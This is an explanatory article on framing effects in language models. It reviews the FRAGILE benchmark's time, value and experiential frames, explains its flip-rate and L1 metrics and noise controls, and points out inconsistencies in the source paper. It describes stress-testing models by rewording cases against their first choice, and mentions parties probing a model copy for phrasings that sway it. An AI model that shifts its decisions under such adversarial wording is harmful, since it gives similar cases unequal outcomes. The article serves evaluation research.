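# How framing changes the binary decisions of language models: time, value and experiential frames

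## What is a framing effect, and what are the three frames?

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by how a decision is described, when its facts and options stay the same. Psychologists have documented framing effects in people for more than forty years, and researchers now look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model a case with two options and record its choice, then describe the same facts differently and see whether the choice changes.

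*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRAGILE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) that centers on three such retellings. A time frame stresses near or distant consequences. A value frame draws attention to one human value without naming it. An experiential frame presents an option or a situation somewhat like a scene. The idea for the test comes from research on human choice, especially one problem about an epidemic.

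### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programs to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose Program A. Another 155 people read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose Program C, the certain option.

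Programs A and C are the same, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so neither option is better in expected lives saved. Support for the sure program still fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, and Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. This kind of wording is called a gain-loss frame. It describes the same outcomes either as gains (lives saved) or as losses (lives lost). A doctor also chooses between gain and loss frames when describing a treatment as having a 90 percent chance of success or a 10 percent chance of failure.

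Their explanation, prospect theory, starts from the claim that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" sets that point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain. Each further gain adds a little less value than the one before, so 200 certain survivors seem worth more than a one-third chance of 600. The word "die" sets the point at no deaths, so every death is a loss, and each further death adds a little less to how bad the outcome feels. If 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks better than a certain 400, so people gamble.

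A framing effect violates the principle that Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call invariance. Under this principle, two versions of a problem that people recognize as equivalent when they see them together should produce the same preference when they see them apart. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rests on several such principles. Theorists have been willing to give up some of them, but Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, treat invariance as the one that everybody accepts. In the 1981 paper, they compare choice with eyesight, where the apparent relative height of two mountains should not reverse when the viewer moves.

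People also accept invariance but keep violating it. Kahneman and Tversky found that respondents who reread both versions of the disease problem still preferred the sure program in one and the gamble in the other, even though they also wanted to be consistent. Sophisticated respondents violated invariance as often as naive ones.

Invariance applies only when the chooser would agree, on reflection, that the two descriptions are the same problem. In the disease problem, one subtraction shows that they are, but most framing in ordinary life can't be checked that way.

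### Identical statements and shifted stress

Political scientists distinguish equivalence framing from emphasis framing (Druckman 2001, *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*). Equivalence framing swaps one statement for a logically identical one, such as 5 percent unemployment for 95 percent employment. Emphasis framing stresses some relevant considerations over others, so its versions can all be true without being logically equivalent. For example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether the question presents it as a matter of free speech or public safety. They also tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes.

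About nine in ten frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames, according to a review cited in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025).

The border between equivalence and emphasis framing is not always sharp. One hard case, from Druckman, is an old survey question about whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. When the question was asked on its own, 36 percent of Americans agreed, but 73 percent agreed when it came straight after one about letting American reporters into a country like Russia. This looks like equivalence because the wording was identical, but Druckman places the effect nearer to emphasis because the earlier question had brought a norm of fair play to mind. Brugman points out that even logically equal statements can carry different information. For example, a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy,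 rather than that one-third oppose it, hints at their own position.

The time, value and experiential frames are all emphasis frames. This is easy to miss in *Framing Matters*, where Hwang and colleagues describe their inputs as semantically equivalent and cite the disease problem as a precursor. They set out to keep the facts constant while deliberately changing the emphasis. The two answers to the disease problem are plainly inconsistent, but the same conclusion does not automatically apply here. Whether a choice should stay the same when the emphasis changes needs a separate argument.

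### The three frames and where they come from

A time frame is wording that stresses either the near or the distant consequences of an option. Hwang and colleagues call it a "temporal slice". The near version refers to days and weeks, with markers like "right now" and "this week", and the distant version refers to months and years, with markers like "over time" and "in the long run". The rewriting rules forbid adding any new kind of consequence, so only the apparent distance of the existing ones may change. For the psychology, Hwang and colleagues cite Chandran and Menon's 2004 study of how temporal framing affects people's judgments of health risk. Brugman describes an equivalence version, in which a politician can report homelessness as families per day or families per year, and multiplication converts one figure into the other. "This week" can't be converted into "in the long run" that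 way, so the time frame is a form of emphasis framing.

A value frame retells the situation so that one human value shapes what seems central, without naming that value. FRAGILE calls this "value-tinted narration". The values come from Schwartz's 1992 theory, which sorts human motivation into ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a moderator's decision about a post that contains harmful ideology. A frame based on benevolence, or concern for the welfare of others, presents the post as unsafe for people, while one based on self-direction, or independent thought, presents it as a contested idea that opens a debate. The rewrite may change emphasis, tone, phrasing and sentence flow, but it may not add facts or recommend an option.

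An experiential frame makes an option or situation concrete and scene-like, which FRAGILE calls "narrative vividness". Present-tense action verbs replace neutral description, so "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The idea comes from construal-level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in 2010 as an account of psychological distance. Roughly, people picture what feels close in concrete detail and what feels far away in the abstract.

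Hwang and colleagues describe the three dimensions as orthogonal, meaning that each can vary without the others. This seems to overstate how separate they are. They say vividness makes consequences feel "more tangible and immediate", but the near version of the time frame also conveys immediacy, so a vivid option tends to sound like one that is happening now.

### One case in four wordings

An invented case shows the frames side by side. The top row is the base prompt, the original wording before any frame.

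| Version | Situation | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | A village clinic has one nurse. An old man who lives alone has run out of his blood-pressure tablets and has asked for a visit. A school expects the nurse for a measles vaccination session for forty pupils. There is time for only one of the two. | Hold the session, which protects the pupils against measles. | Visit the man, which keeps his blood pressure under control. |
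| Time frame | Same as the base prompt | Hold the session, which in the long run protects the pupils against measles. | Visit the man, which keeps his blood pressure under control right now, this week. |
| Value frame (benevolence) | An old man has asked the village nurse to come. The tablets that control his blood pressure have run out, and he lives alone, with nobody else in the house. A school also expects the nurse, for a measles vaccination session for forty pupils. The clinic has no other nurse, and there is time for only one of the two. | Same as the base prompt | Same as the base prompt |
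| Experiential frame | Same as the base prompt | Same as the base prompt | Walk up to the man's door and put the tablets in his hand, keeping his blood pressure under control. |

The rewrites are for a model that chose Option A, the vaccination session, on the base prompt, because Hwang and colleagues design each frame to favor the option the model did not choose. The time frame makes the rejected visit near and the preferred session distant. The value frame leaves both options unchanged and describes the situation from the old man's perspective. The experiential frame changes only the description of the visit. A flip occurs if the model now picks the visit.

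The numbers of tablets, pupils and nurses are the same in every row. The wording may still sway a reader, most of all in the value frame, which puts the old man first and mentions the school as an afterthought.

### How a model arrives at an answer

The models in these tests are instruction-tuned. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, so it treats an instruction as text to complete rather than as a command (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. This changes the model's probabilities so that a question is more likely to be followed by an answer than by, say, another question. Developers usually then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to teach the model which responses are better.

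Underneath, an instruction-tuned model still predicts. For every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, it computes a raw score, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the prompt demands a bare "A" or "B", the whole decision comes down to two of these scores. Write them as a and b, and ignore every other token. Then

p(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

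where T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model controls. A low temperature sharpens the difference between the options and a high one flattens it. Suppose A's score is one point above B's. At a temperature of 1 the model gives A a probability of 73 percent. At 0.7, the setting that Hwang and colleagues use, A gets 81 percent.

The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. This step, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce different answers. If A has a probability of 81 percent, two runs of the same prompt will disagree about 31 percent of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), which deals with models that write computer code, describes this variation as genuine uncertainty in the model's output and not a bug. The variation may only change a variable's name in code, but it changes the whole decision when the answer is a single letter.

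Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation, because the program then always takes the most likely token, but it doesn't fully eliminate it. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that models served over the internet can still vary from run to run at zero. Hwang and colleagues instead sample every prompt ten times and take the majority answer, which makes the result more stable but not certain. A single changed answer after a change of wording is weak evidence of a framing effect, because the model might have changed its answer anyway.

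### Why wording matters in triage, law and moral advice

Framing can change people's medical choices. In a study described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper, McNeil and colleagues gave people statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Only 18 percent of respondents preferred radiation when the figures were given as survival, compared with 44 percent when the same figures were given as deaths. Reducing the immediate risk of death from 10 percent to zero evidently seems like a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90 percent to 100. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients.

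A model that helps with triage, the ranking of patients when care is scarce, would read descriptions written in a hurry. If the wording affects its ranking, two patients in the same condition can get different places in the queue because one paramedic writes more vividly than another, and neither patient would find out.

In a legal case, each side already writes its brief to present the facts as favorably as it can, and the judge reads both briefs knowing this. If a model's decisions shifted with emphasis, the parties would have a reason to exploit that, and they could test phrasings on a copy of the model until one worked. Similar cases would then get different outcomes depending on which side wrote more skillfully. Hwang and colleagues say that developers increasingly deploy these models for legal reasoning, and FRAGILE includes cases from the United States Supreme Court.

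People who ask a model for moral advice have already framed the problem. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague or break a promise tells the story with their own sense of what is urgent and who deserves sympathy. A model that follows this emphasis repeats the asker's own leaning as if it were a second opinion. The asker sees only one answer to one version of the story, and that answer may sound confident. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people can be confident in a choice and still choose differently under another frame, and they recommended framing a problem in more than one way before trusting the result.

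## How are frames built and flips counted?

FRAGILE contains 24,070 cases in which a model must choose between two options. Hwang and colleagues took them from earlier datasets in four fields: moral dilemmas, medical triage, United States Supreme Court cases, and role conflicts, where a person can meet only one of two duties. They used other language models to write the frames, filtered the results, and then directed each frame toward the option the tested model had rejected. The flip rate therefore measures how often a model switches when a frame pushes against its original choice.

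### From source texts to two options

Several of the datasets did not originally offer two options. One of the moral sources, GGB, appears to be the Greatest Good Benchmark, a questionnaire about utilitarianism. Hwang and colleagues cite an older paper for it, on a moral-judgment system named Delphi, but their cases fit the questionnaire, including one about sacrificing a child to save civilization. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) expands a psychological scale from nine statements to 90. Some are about harming a person for a greater good, and others are about serving the greater good at a cost to oneself. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reuses the statements to study cooperation between models.

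Hwang and colleagues needed decisions rather than ratings, so they had two models, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each turn the source text into a case with options. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, picked the better draft. The Supreme Court cases went through the same process, although they already offered a clear choice between ruling for the petitioner, who brought the case to the Court, and ruling for the respondent.

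FRAGILE changed the triage cases more. They come from *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024), which took 87 patient descriptions from materials used to train medical staff for mass-casualty incidents. In *TRIAGE*, the model sorts one patient at a time into one of four categories: minor injuries, serious injuries that can wait some hours, injuries that need treatment within the hour, and injuries that the patient will probably not survive. In FRAGILE, the model chooses between patients. *TRIAGE* had already varied the wording, describing the categories neutrally, in terms of actions or in terms of outcomes, and models did best with the neutral descriptions.

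The second triage source is *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which prompted the model to reason and then choose. FRAGILE keeps only the choice.

The two triage sources receive different frames. Hwang and colleagues leave TRIAGE out of the value frames because its patient notes have no story to retell, and the other set out of the time and experiential frames because its options are too short to rewrite. However, their results for two commercial models do include experiential frames on that second set. At least in medicine, comparing frames therefore partly means comparing different cases.

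Role conflicts account for 15,736 of the 24,070 cases, nearly two-thirds. Shin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RoleConflictBench*, paired social roles such as grandfather and police officer and gave each role a situation with an urgency level from 1 (routine) to 3 (critical). Combining 1,546 pairs of roles with the nine possible pairs of urgency levels gives 13,914 short stories. The urgency levels also determine the right answer, since a critical situation should come before a routine one. When Shin and colleagues asked three people which of two situations was more urgent, the majority agreed with the assigned levels in 98 percent of 300 sampled cases.

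FRAGILE has more role conflicts than *RoleConflictBench* has stories. This may be because FRAGILE uses the parts of the stories rather than the finished stories. Its prompts list the role, obligation level, situation and expectation on a single line.

Role conflicts dominate the benchmark but probably have less weight in the averages. In the detailed results for three smaller models, every percentage for role conflicts ends in .0, .3, .5 or .8, as rounded percentages of 400 cases would. The TRIAGE percentages follow the same pattern. Hwang and colleagues seem to have drawn samples of similar size from most of their sources, so a published average would rest on far fewer than 24,070 cases.

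Hwang and colleagues also copied every case with the two options swapped, which brings the total to 48,140. A model may favor the letter A or whichever option comes first, and the swapped copies help distinguish this bias from a preference for what the option says.

### Writing and filtering the frames

Building a value frame takes two steps. First, a model lists two or three perspectives from which each option looks defensible, and assigns each perspective one of Schwartz's ten values. Then a model rewrites the situation around one of these perspectives, at roughly the original length. Hwang and colleagues use three generators (gpt-5.4-nano, gemini-3.1-flash-lite and deepseek-v3) because a single model's biases could distort the frames.

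The generator builds time and experiential frames in only one step, rewriting one option at a time. It writes a near and a distant version of each option for the time frames, and a vivid and a flat version for the experiential frames. The flat version is an abstract, policy-like description with no action verbs or sensory detail.

It is unclear which model writes these versions, because one passage in the appendix of *Framing Matters* names gpt-5.4-nano and another names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second would be awkward because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also one of the three main models under test, so it would be tested on frames in its own phrasing while the other two were tested on frames in another model's.

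Another model, gpt-4.1-mini, grades every rewrite on four criteria, each from 1 to 5. The thresholds are easier to judge next to what the grading rubric allows at that score:

| Criterion | What it checks | Lowest passing score | What a text with that score may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural integrity | The original facts survive | 3 | One or two peripheral details added or removed |
| Framing purity | The text does not argue for an option | 3 | One clear instance of explicit advocacy |
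| Framing salience | A reader can notice the frame | 2 | A minimal trace of the frame that is very hard to find |
| Naturalness | The text reads fluently | 2 | Several awkward passages |

These minimum scores are low, since a rewrite can openly recommend an option once and still pass, even though a frame is supposed to change only the emphasis. Most texts scored much higher than the minimum, and the averages among those that passed the filter range from about 4.3 to just under 5, depending on the criterion and the type of frame. But the averages can't rule out a minority of bad rewrites, and a few texts that openly advocate an option could produce a good number of flips.

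When a text fails, Hwang and colleagues send it to a different generator for another attempt and discard it if it fails again. If several versions of one frame pass, they keep only one, but the appendix contains two rules for choosing it. The first is to keep the version with the highest framing salience, and the second is to keep the one with the highest total for integrity, salience and purity. The difference matters because the first rule selects the most noticeable version, which is probably also the one most likely to change a choice.

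After filtering, the benchmark has 428,396 value rewrites, 190,104 time rewrites and 95,272 experiential ones.

To check the language model's grading, Hwang and colleagues asked three graduate-level researchers with backgrounds in linguistics and discourse analysis to score a sample with the same rubric. They compared the scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the texts in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for naturalness, 0.77 for salience, 0.75 for purity and 0.62 for structural integrity. The model's scores differed from the human averages by about a quarter of a point.

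The quarter of a point is limited evidence of agreement, because nearly all the scores are close to 5. For structural integrity, the human averages were 4.51, 4.72 and 4.76 for the three types of frame. A grader that gave every text a 5 would have been off by only about a third of a point, assuming the sample had equal numbers of each type. The correlations are better evidence, but the weakest is for structural integrity, the criterion for whether a framed case is still the same case.

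### Every frame works against the first choice

The tested model first answers the base prompt, and only then do Hwang and colleagues choose which rewrites to use.

A time frame uses near-term wording for the option the model rejected and long-term wording for the one it preferred. The clinic example showed the wording for a model that chose the vaccination session, and a model that chose the visit would get the two wordings swapped. An experiential frame uses vivid wording for the rejected option. It may also use flat wording for the preferred option, since the appendix describes assigning opposite poles to the two options. A value frame retells the situation through a value that supports the rejected option.

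Two models that disagree about the base prompt therefore face different framed prompts. FRAGILE is a stress test fitted to each model separately, and it measures how often a push against the model's choice can overturn that choice. This is reasonable to measure because the parties to a lawsuit could search for such a push.

A drawback of this design is that any flip must be to the option the frame favors, because there are only two options and every frame opposes the model's first choice. The conference abstract of *FRAGILE* reports that flips "consistently follow the framing's intended direction", as evidence that the frame governs the decision, but this would be true of any model. A model that ignored the text and tossed a coin would flip in half of the cases, and every flip would follow the intended direction.

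For the same reason, the flip rate can't show that models favor near-term wording over long-term wording. Testing that would require running the same cases with the assignment reversed, so that the preferred option sounds near and the rejected one distant. Suppose a model flips in 20 of 100 cases under FRAGILE's assignment. If it flips in only 5 under the reversed one, it does seem to favor near-term wording. If it flips in 20 again, the direction of the frame makes no difference and the flips come from the rewriting itself. Hwang and colleagues compare their flip rates with a paraphrase baseline, which helps separate a frame's effect from that of rewording in general, but a neutral paraphrase doesn't test direction.

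Other benchmarks do vary the direction. *FramingQA* (2026), which covers law, medicine, finance and robotics, asks about the same facts with questions that name either the correct answer or a wrong one. A model that follows the frame should be more accurate when the question names the correct answer and less accurate when it names a wrong one, while a model that is merely unstable should not show this pattern. These frames differ from FRAGILE's because they work through an assumption inside the question, but the two-sided design would also work for FRAGILE's frames.

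FRAGILE's flip rate also doesn't estimate how often wording changes a model's decision in ordinary use. A paramedic who writes a vivid note doesn't know which patient the model would otherwise have picked. About half of the time, the note would describe the patient the model already favored. If frames that support the model's first choice never cause a flip, frames that support a randomly chosen option would flip about half as many decisions as FRAGILE's do.

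A flip can correct a mistake. TRIAGE and *RoleConflictBench* both have right answers, but a change from the wrong patient to the right one adds as much to the flip rate as the opposite change. Shin and colleagues scored ten models on how closely their choices followed urgency. A model that always follows urgency would score 0, one that chooses at random would score 50, and one that ranks the roles and ignores the situation would score 125. The ten models scored between 72 and 86, so many first choices in role conflicts were presumably wrong by this standard, and some flips may have corrected them.

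Nor is a low flip rate always a good sign. A model that prints "A" whatever the prompt contains never flips.

### Where the frame goes

One passage in the appendix conflicts with the account above of time and experiential frames. It describes all three kinds of frame as a prefix or suffix to the situation that leaves the list of options unchanged. But the prompts for time and experiential frames instruct the generator to rewrite a single option, and assigning near-term wording to one option and long-term wording to the other makes little sense unless the options change.

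The more likely reading is that the options were rewritten, not prefixed, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the test. A prefix leaves the neutral description in place, so the model reads both versions and the prompt gets longer, whereas a rewrite replaces the neutral description. A model's decision might well flip under one method and not the other.

The role conflicts may be part of the explanation, because in those cases a description of the situation can also describe an option. In one published example, a clerk "hands you an alert" in the base prompt and "snaps an alert into your hands" in the experiential version. The sentence describes both a judge's situation and one of the two duties the model must choose between.

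### One word, ten times

Every prompt contains the situation, the two options on labeled lines, and an instruction to output one of the allowed decisions and nothing else. The settings limit the output to a single token, so a flip rate from FRAGILE describes a model's immediate answer. Shin and colleagues, by contrast, asked for a brief rationale along with the choice.

Each majority answer comes from ten samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The top-p setting limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together reach 95 percent probability, so if A alone has 96 percent, the program never draws B.

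The majority vote over ten draws is reliable when the model has a clear preference. If each draw has an 80 percent chance of giving A, the vote goes to B less than 1 percent of the time. At 60 percent, it goes to B about 17 percent of the time and ties another 20 percent, so the model's decision can easily flip between two runs of the same prompt.

Repeated samples can also provide a baseline for measuring framing effects. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of gain-loss frames, runs each prompt three times and compares the disagreement between frames with the disagreement between repeats of the same prompt. FRAGILE's ten samples contain similar information, but the vote reduces them to one letter before flips are counted.

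The allowed decisions are A, B and "tie", but the counting rules recognize only A and B, and the program discards any other response before it calculates the shares. Suppose that a model answers "tie" six times, A three times and B once. FRAGILE would record A with 75 percent of the valid answers, even though most of the model's answers were ties. Elsewhere the appendix mentions "a possible tie class" in the distributions it compares, which suggests that ties do count. If they don't, the flip rate misses every case in which a frame changes the decision from A or B to "tie".

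### Flip rate and L1 distance

The flip rate is the simpler of the two measures. For N cases, with c for the majority answer,

flip rate = (number of cases where c(framed) ≠ c(base)) / N

It treats every change of answer alike. A model that moves from 51 percent for A to 49 percent counts as one flip, and so does a model that moves from 99 percent to 1 percent. Hwang and colleagues therefore also measure how far the probabilities move. If p is the distribution over the options under the base prompt and q is the distribution under the frame, the L1 distance is

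L1 = |p(A) − q(A)| + |p(B) − q(B)|

It is 0 when nothing changes and 2 when all of the probability moves from one option to the other.

p and q may be the shares among the ten samples, or they may come directly from the model's probabilities for the first token. The appendix describes a confidence score computed the second way, and the detailed results for the smaller models define L1 as a distance between these confidence distributions. The two measures can differ noticeably, because a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 both exaggerate the leading option in the samples. Ten draws can therefore be unanimous even when the model gives the other option some probability.

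Hwang and colleagues call a shift large if its L1 distance is at least 0.3. Combining this threshold with the flip count sorts all cases into four groups. The examples in the table are invented, and the first number in each is the probability of A under the base prompt.

| Group | Label in FRAGILE | Example: probability of A | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, large shift | FH | 80% to 30% | 1.0 |
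| Flip, small shift | FL | 55% to 45% | 0.2 |
| No flip, large shift | NH | 95% to 60% | 0.7 |
| No flip, small shift | NL | 90% to 85% | 0.1 |

The grouping adds information that the flip rate lacks. A flip with a small shift means the model was close to undecided, so it is hard to call a serious failure. A large shift without a flip is more worrying than the unchanged answer suggests, because the model lost much of its preference and a slightly stronger frame might have reversed the answer. Only the group with a small shift and no flip is stable in both preference and answer.

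Hwang and colleagues treat a flip with a large shift as the most severe failure and call it a high-confidence flip, but a large shift doesn't guarantee a confident answer. A model that goes from 90 percent for A to 45 percent has shifted a lot but ends with hardly any preference. In an extra test with three patients to choose from, the label FH instead means a flip toward a higher-ranked patient, so readers need to check which meaning applies before comparing these percentages.

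### The missing factor of two

Take a case in which the ten samples move from 6 A and 4 B under the base prompt to 4 A and 6 B under the frame. The majority answer changes from A to B, so this is a flip. For the size of the shift, the formula in the main text of *Framing Matters* gives

|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.4

This is above 0.3, so the shift is large. The appendix section that defines the four groups uses a formula that halves the sum, which gives 0.2, so the same shift is small. The appendix returns to the unhalved formula a few paragraphs later.

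Either formula would work on its own. Halving changes the scale from 0–2 to 0–1, which makes the result the share of probability that has moved between the options. But the threshold stays at 0.3, so a shift counts as large once 30 percentage points have moved on the halved scale, compared with 15 on the unhalved scale.

The argument for the 0.3 threshold depends on the halved formula. Hwang and colleagues defend 0.3 partly because it equals a move of 30 percentage points, such as a model going from 65/35 to 35/65. The unhalved formula gives 0.6 for that example. Their other main argument is that plain paraphrases produce average distances of only 0.05 to 0.20, so 0.3 lies above what they call the ceiling of lexical noise. But these are averages, and individual paraphrases can go well beyond them.

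So which formula produced the published results? For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under value frames, Hwang and colleagues report a mean L1 distance of 0.687 with a standard deviation of 0.714. On a scale from 0 to 1, those two numbers can't occur together. The values are most spread out when every one of them is either 0 or 1. To reach a mean of 0.687, 68.7 percent of them would have to be 1, and the standard deviation would be

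√(0.687 × (1 − 0.687)) ≈ 0.46

On a scale from 0 to 1, distances with a mean of 0.687 can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.687 × (1 − 0.687)), or about 0.46. On a scale from 0 to 2, the limit is √(0.687 × (2 − 0.687)), or about 0.95, which allows the reported 0.714. Hwang and colleagues must therefore have used the unhalved formula here. A result for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also supports this, since its mean distance on the triage cases under time frames is 1.169, which is more than 1.

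However, the results may not all use the same formula. *Framing Matters* breaks down the same base results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once in the main comparison of methods for reducing flips and once in an appendix test of added instructions. The two breakdowns for value frames are below.

| Group | Main comparison | Test of added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, large shift | 20.9% | 30.5% |
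| Flip, small shift | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| No flip, large shift | 2.8% | 13.9% |
| No flip, small shift | 57.3% | 46.2% |

The flip rate is 39.9 percent in both columns, but the second has more large shifts, both among the flips and among the unchanged answers. This is what one would expect if the first column used the halved formula and the second the unhalved one. The time and experiential frames show the same pattern for LLaMA, whereas the figures for Mistral and Qwen are identical in the two places. This doesn't prove that the formulas differed, but it is hard to think of a simpler explanation.

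The share of LLaMA's flips that come with a large shift is about half in the first column and about three-quarters in the second. In the main comparison, LLaMA has far fewer large-shift flips than Mistral (20.9 percent against 34.8), even though it flips more often, but much of that gap disappears with the second column's figures. The mean distances have a similar problem. LLaMA's mean of 0.399 under value frames, with a standard deviation of 0.416, is possible on either scale, so a difference in units could partly explain why LLaMA looks steadier than Qwen, whose mean is 0.687.

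The flip rates themselves use neither formula, so this particular error leaves them untouched.

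## How many flips come from the frame and not from noise?

FRAGILE's majority votes can differ between two runs of the same prompt, so a model can flip without any frame. How often this happens depends on how close the model is to undecided.

Suppose each draw gives A with a probability of 0.55. Over ten draws, A wins a majority 50.4 percent of the time and ties 23.4 percent of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, the vote goes to A with probability

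q = 0.504 + 0.234 / 2 = 0.621

Two independent votes disagree when one goes to A and the other to B, in either order, so the chance of a flip is

2 × q × (1 − q) = 2 × 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.47

With no frame at all, this model would flip 47 percent of the time. A model with a firm preference almost never would.

| Chance of A on each draw | Chance that the vote goes to A | Chance that two votes disagree |
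|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 62% | 47% |
| 60% | 73% | 39% |
| 70% | 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 98% | 4% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

The noise in a flip rate therefore depends on how many close calls the benchmark contains. Suppose a model chooses one option 55 percent of the time on a fifth of the cases and always gives the same answer on the rest. Two runs of the same prompts will then differ on almost 10 percent of all cases, and all of those flips will come from the undecided fifth.

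### Controls for noise and wording

The most direct control is to send the same prompt again. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save from death, and added short cues that favored one group, such as a user's stated preference. They also adapted two existing tests, one on social stereotypes and one on everyday dilemmas. When they reran the prompts without a cue, the share of answers for one option changed by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, depending on the test, while the cues shifted it by 12 to 18 points. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gain-loss frames also caused much more disagreement than repeated prompts did.

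Single decisions can be unstable even when the average drifts only a little. Each share in the life-saving test combines several hundred answers, so random changes in opposite directions cancel out, but a flip count includes all of them.

Repeating a prompt also can't show how a model reacts to a change in wording alone. To measure this, Hwang and colleagues paraphrase their cases by back-translation (translating them into another language and back). This changes the words but should keep the meaning, and the resulting flip rate is the paraphrase baseline. The baseline also includes sampling noise, because both decisions being compared are votes over ten samples. FRAGILE gives no separate flip rate for repeats, so it is hard to tell how much of the baseline comes from chance and how much from the new wording.

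Another control is to swap the option labels. A model that answers "A" in both orders has chosen opposite options, so it has no settled choice for a frame to overturn. Only comparing the answers to both versions of a case reveals this. Blandfort and colleagues ask half of their repeats in each order and pool the answers. If FRAGILE counts the two versions as separate cases, some position bias stays in the flip rate.

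A frame may also add words to a prompt, and extra words can change a model's decision regardless of their meaning. Blandfort and colleagues tested this by showing models either a survey about which group people would rather save or an irrelevant one about which group listens to more jazz. For most models, relevant cues had more than twice the effect of irrelevant ones. But Llama 3.3 70B, when it answered without reasoning first, reacted more to the jazz survey than to the relevant one. In another test, a wrong sum at the end of the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's preference for saving poor people over rich people by about 11 points. FRAGILE's time frames also add phrases, so a comparison with neutral phrases of the same length would have been useful.

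### Counting flips in both directions

Framing cases in both directions, which FRAGILE doesn't do, separates a frame's directional effect from noise. Suppose a frame favors A in every case, whatever the model chose at first. Noise alone would produce as many flips from A to B as from B to A on average, even in a model that usually picks A, because the votes before and after framing would come from the same distribution. If 15 of 100 cases flip to A and 5 flip to B, the flip rate is 20 percent, but only the surplus of 10 flips to A is evidence that the model follows the frame's direction.

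Blandfort and colleagues ran every comparison with no cue, with a cue toward one group and with the matching cue toward the other. One result for GPT-5.2 without reasoning shows why the extra runs are useful. With no cue, the model chose to save the old over the young 42 percent of the time. This fell to 11 percent when the user preferred the young and to 26 percent when the user preferred the old. The direction of the cue made a difference of 15 points, but both cues moved the model away from saving the old.

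A backfire is a shift against the cue. Backfires made up about 18 percent of the statistically significant effects in the life-saving test, but almost none of those in the everyday dilemmas. These cues openly pressure the model and FRAGILE's frames do not, so backfires may be rarer in FRAGILE. FRAGILE would not count them anyway, because a frame that backfires strengthens the model's first choice instead of flipping it.

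### What remains after the paraphrase baseline

Hwang and colleagues report framed and paraphrased flip rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, three fairly small models that anyone can download. The last column below gives the difference between the two rates.

| Frame | Model | Flip rate under the frame | Paraphrase baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Llama | 39.9% | 18.0% | 21.9 |
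| Value | Mistral | 36.3% | 21.4% | 14.9 |
| Value | Qwen | 47.2% | 21.5% | 25.7 |
| Time | Llama | 30.2% | 23.3% | 6.9 |
| Time | Mistral | 23.0% | 15.9% | 7.1 |
| Time | Qwen | 37.9% | 19.8% | 18.1 |
| Experiential | Llama | 17.4% | 18.5% | −1.1 |
| Experiential | Mistral | 8.6% | 11.3% | −2.7 |
| Experiential | Qwen | 14.0% | 14.0% | 0.0 |

Value frames cause more flips than paraphrasing for every model in all four fields, with differences ranging from 6 points (Mistral on role conflicts) to 32 (Llama on medical triage). Time frames also cause more flips than paraphrasing on average, but the difference varies widely. In triage it is between 32 and 44 points, while Mistral flips less under time frames than under paraphrases in moral dilemmas and role conflicts.

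Experiential frames cause no more flips than paraphrases. Their flip rate is at most 4 points above the paraphrase baseline in every field, and chance alone can produce a difference of 5 or 6 points if each field contributes about 400 cases, as the rounded percentages suggest. Hwang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their averages, where the gap is 21.3 points for value frames, 8.6 for time frames and about zero for experiential ones.

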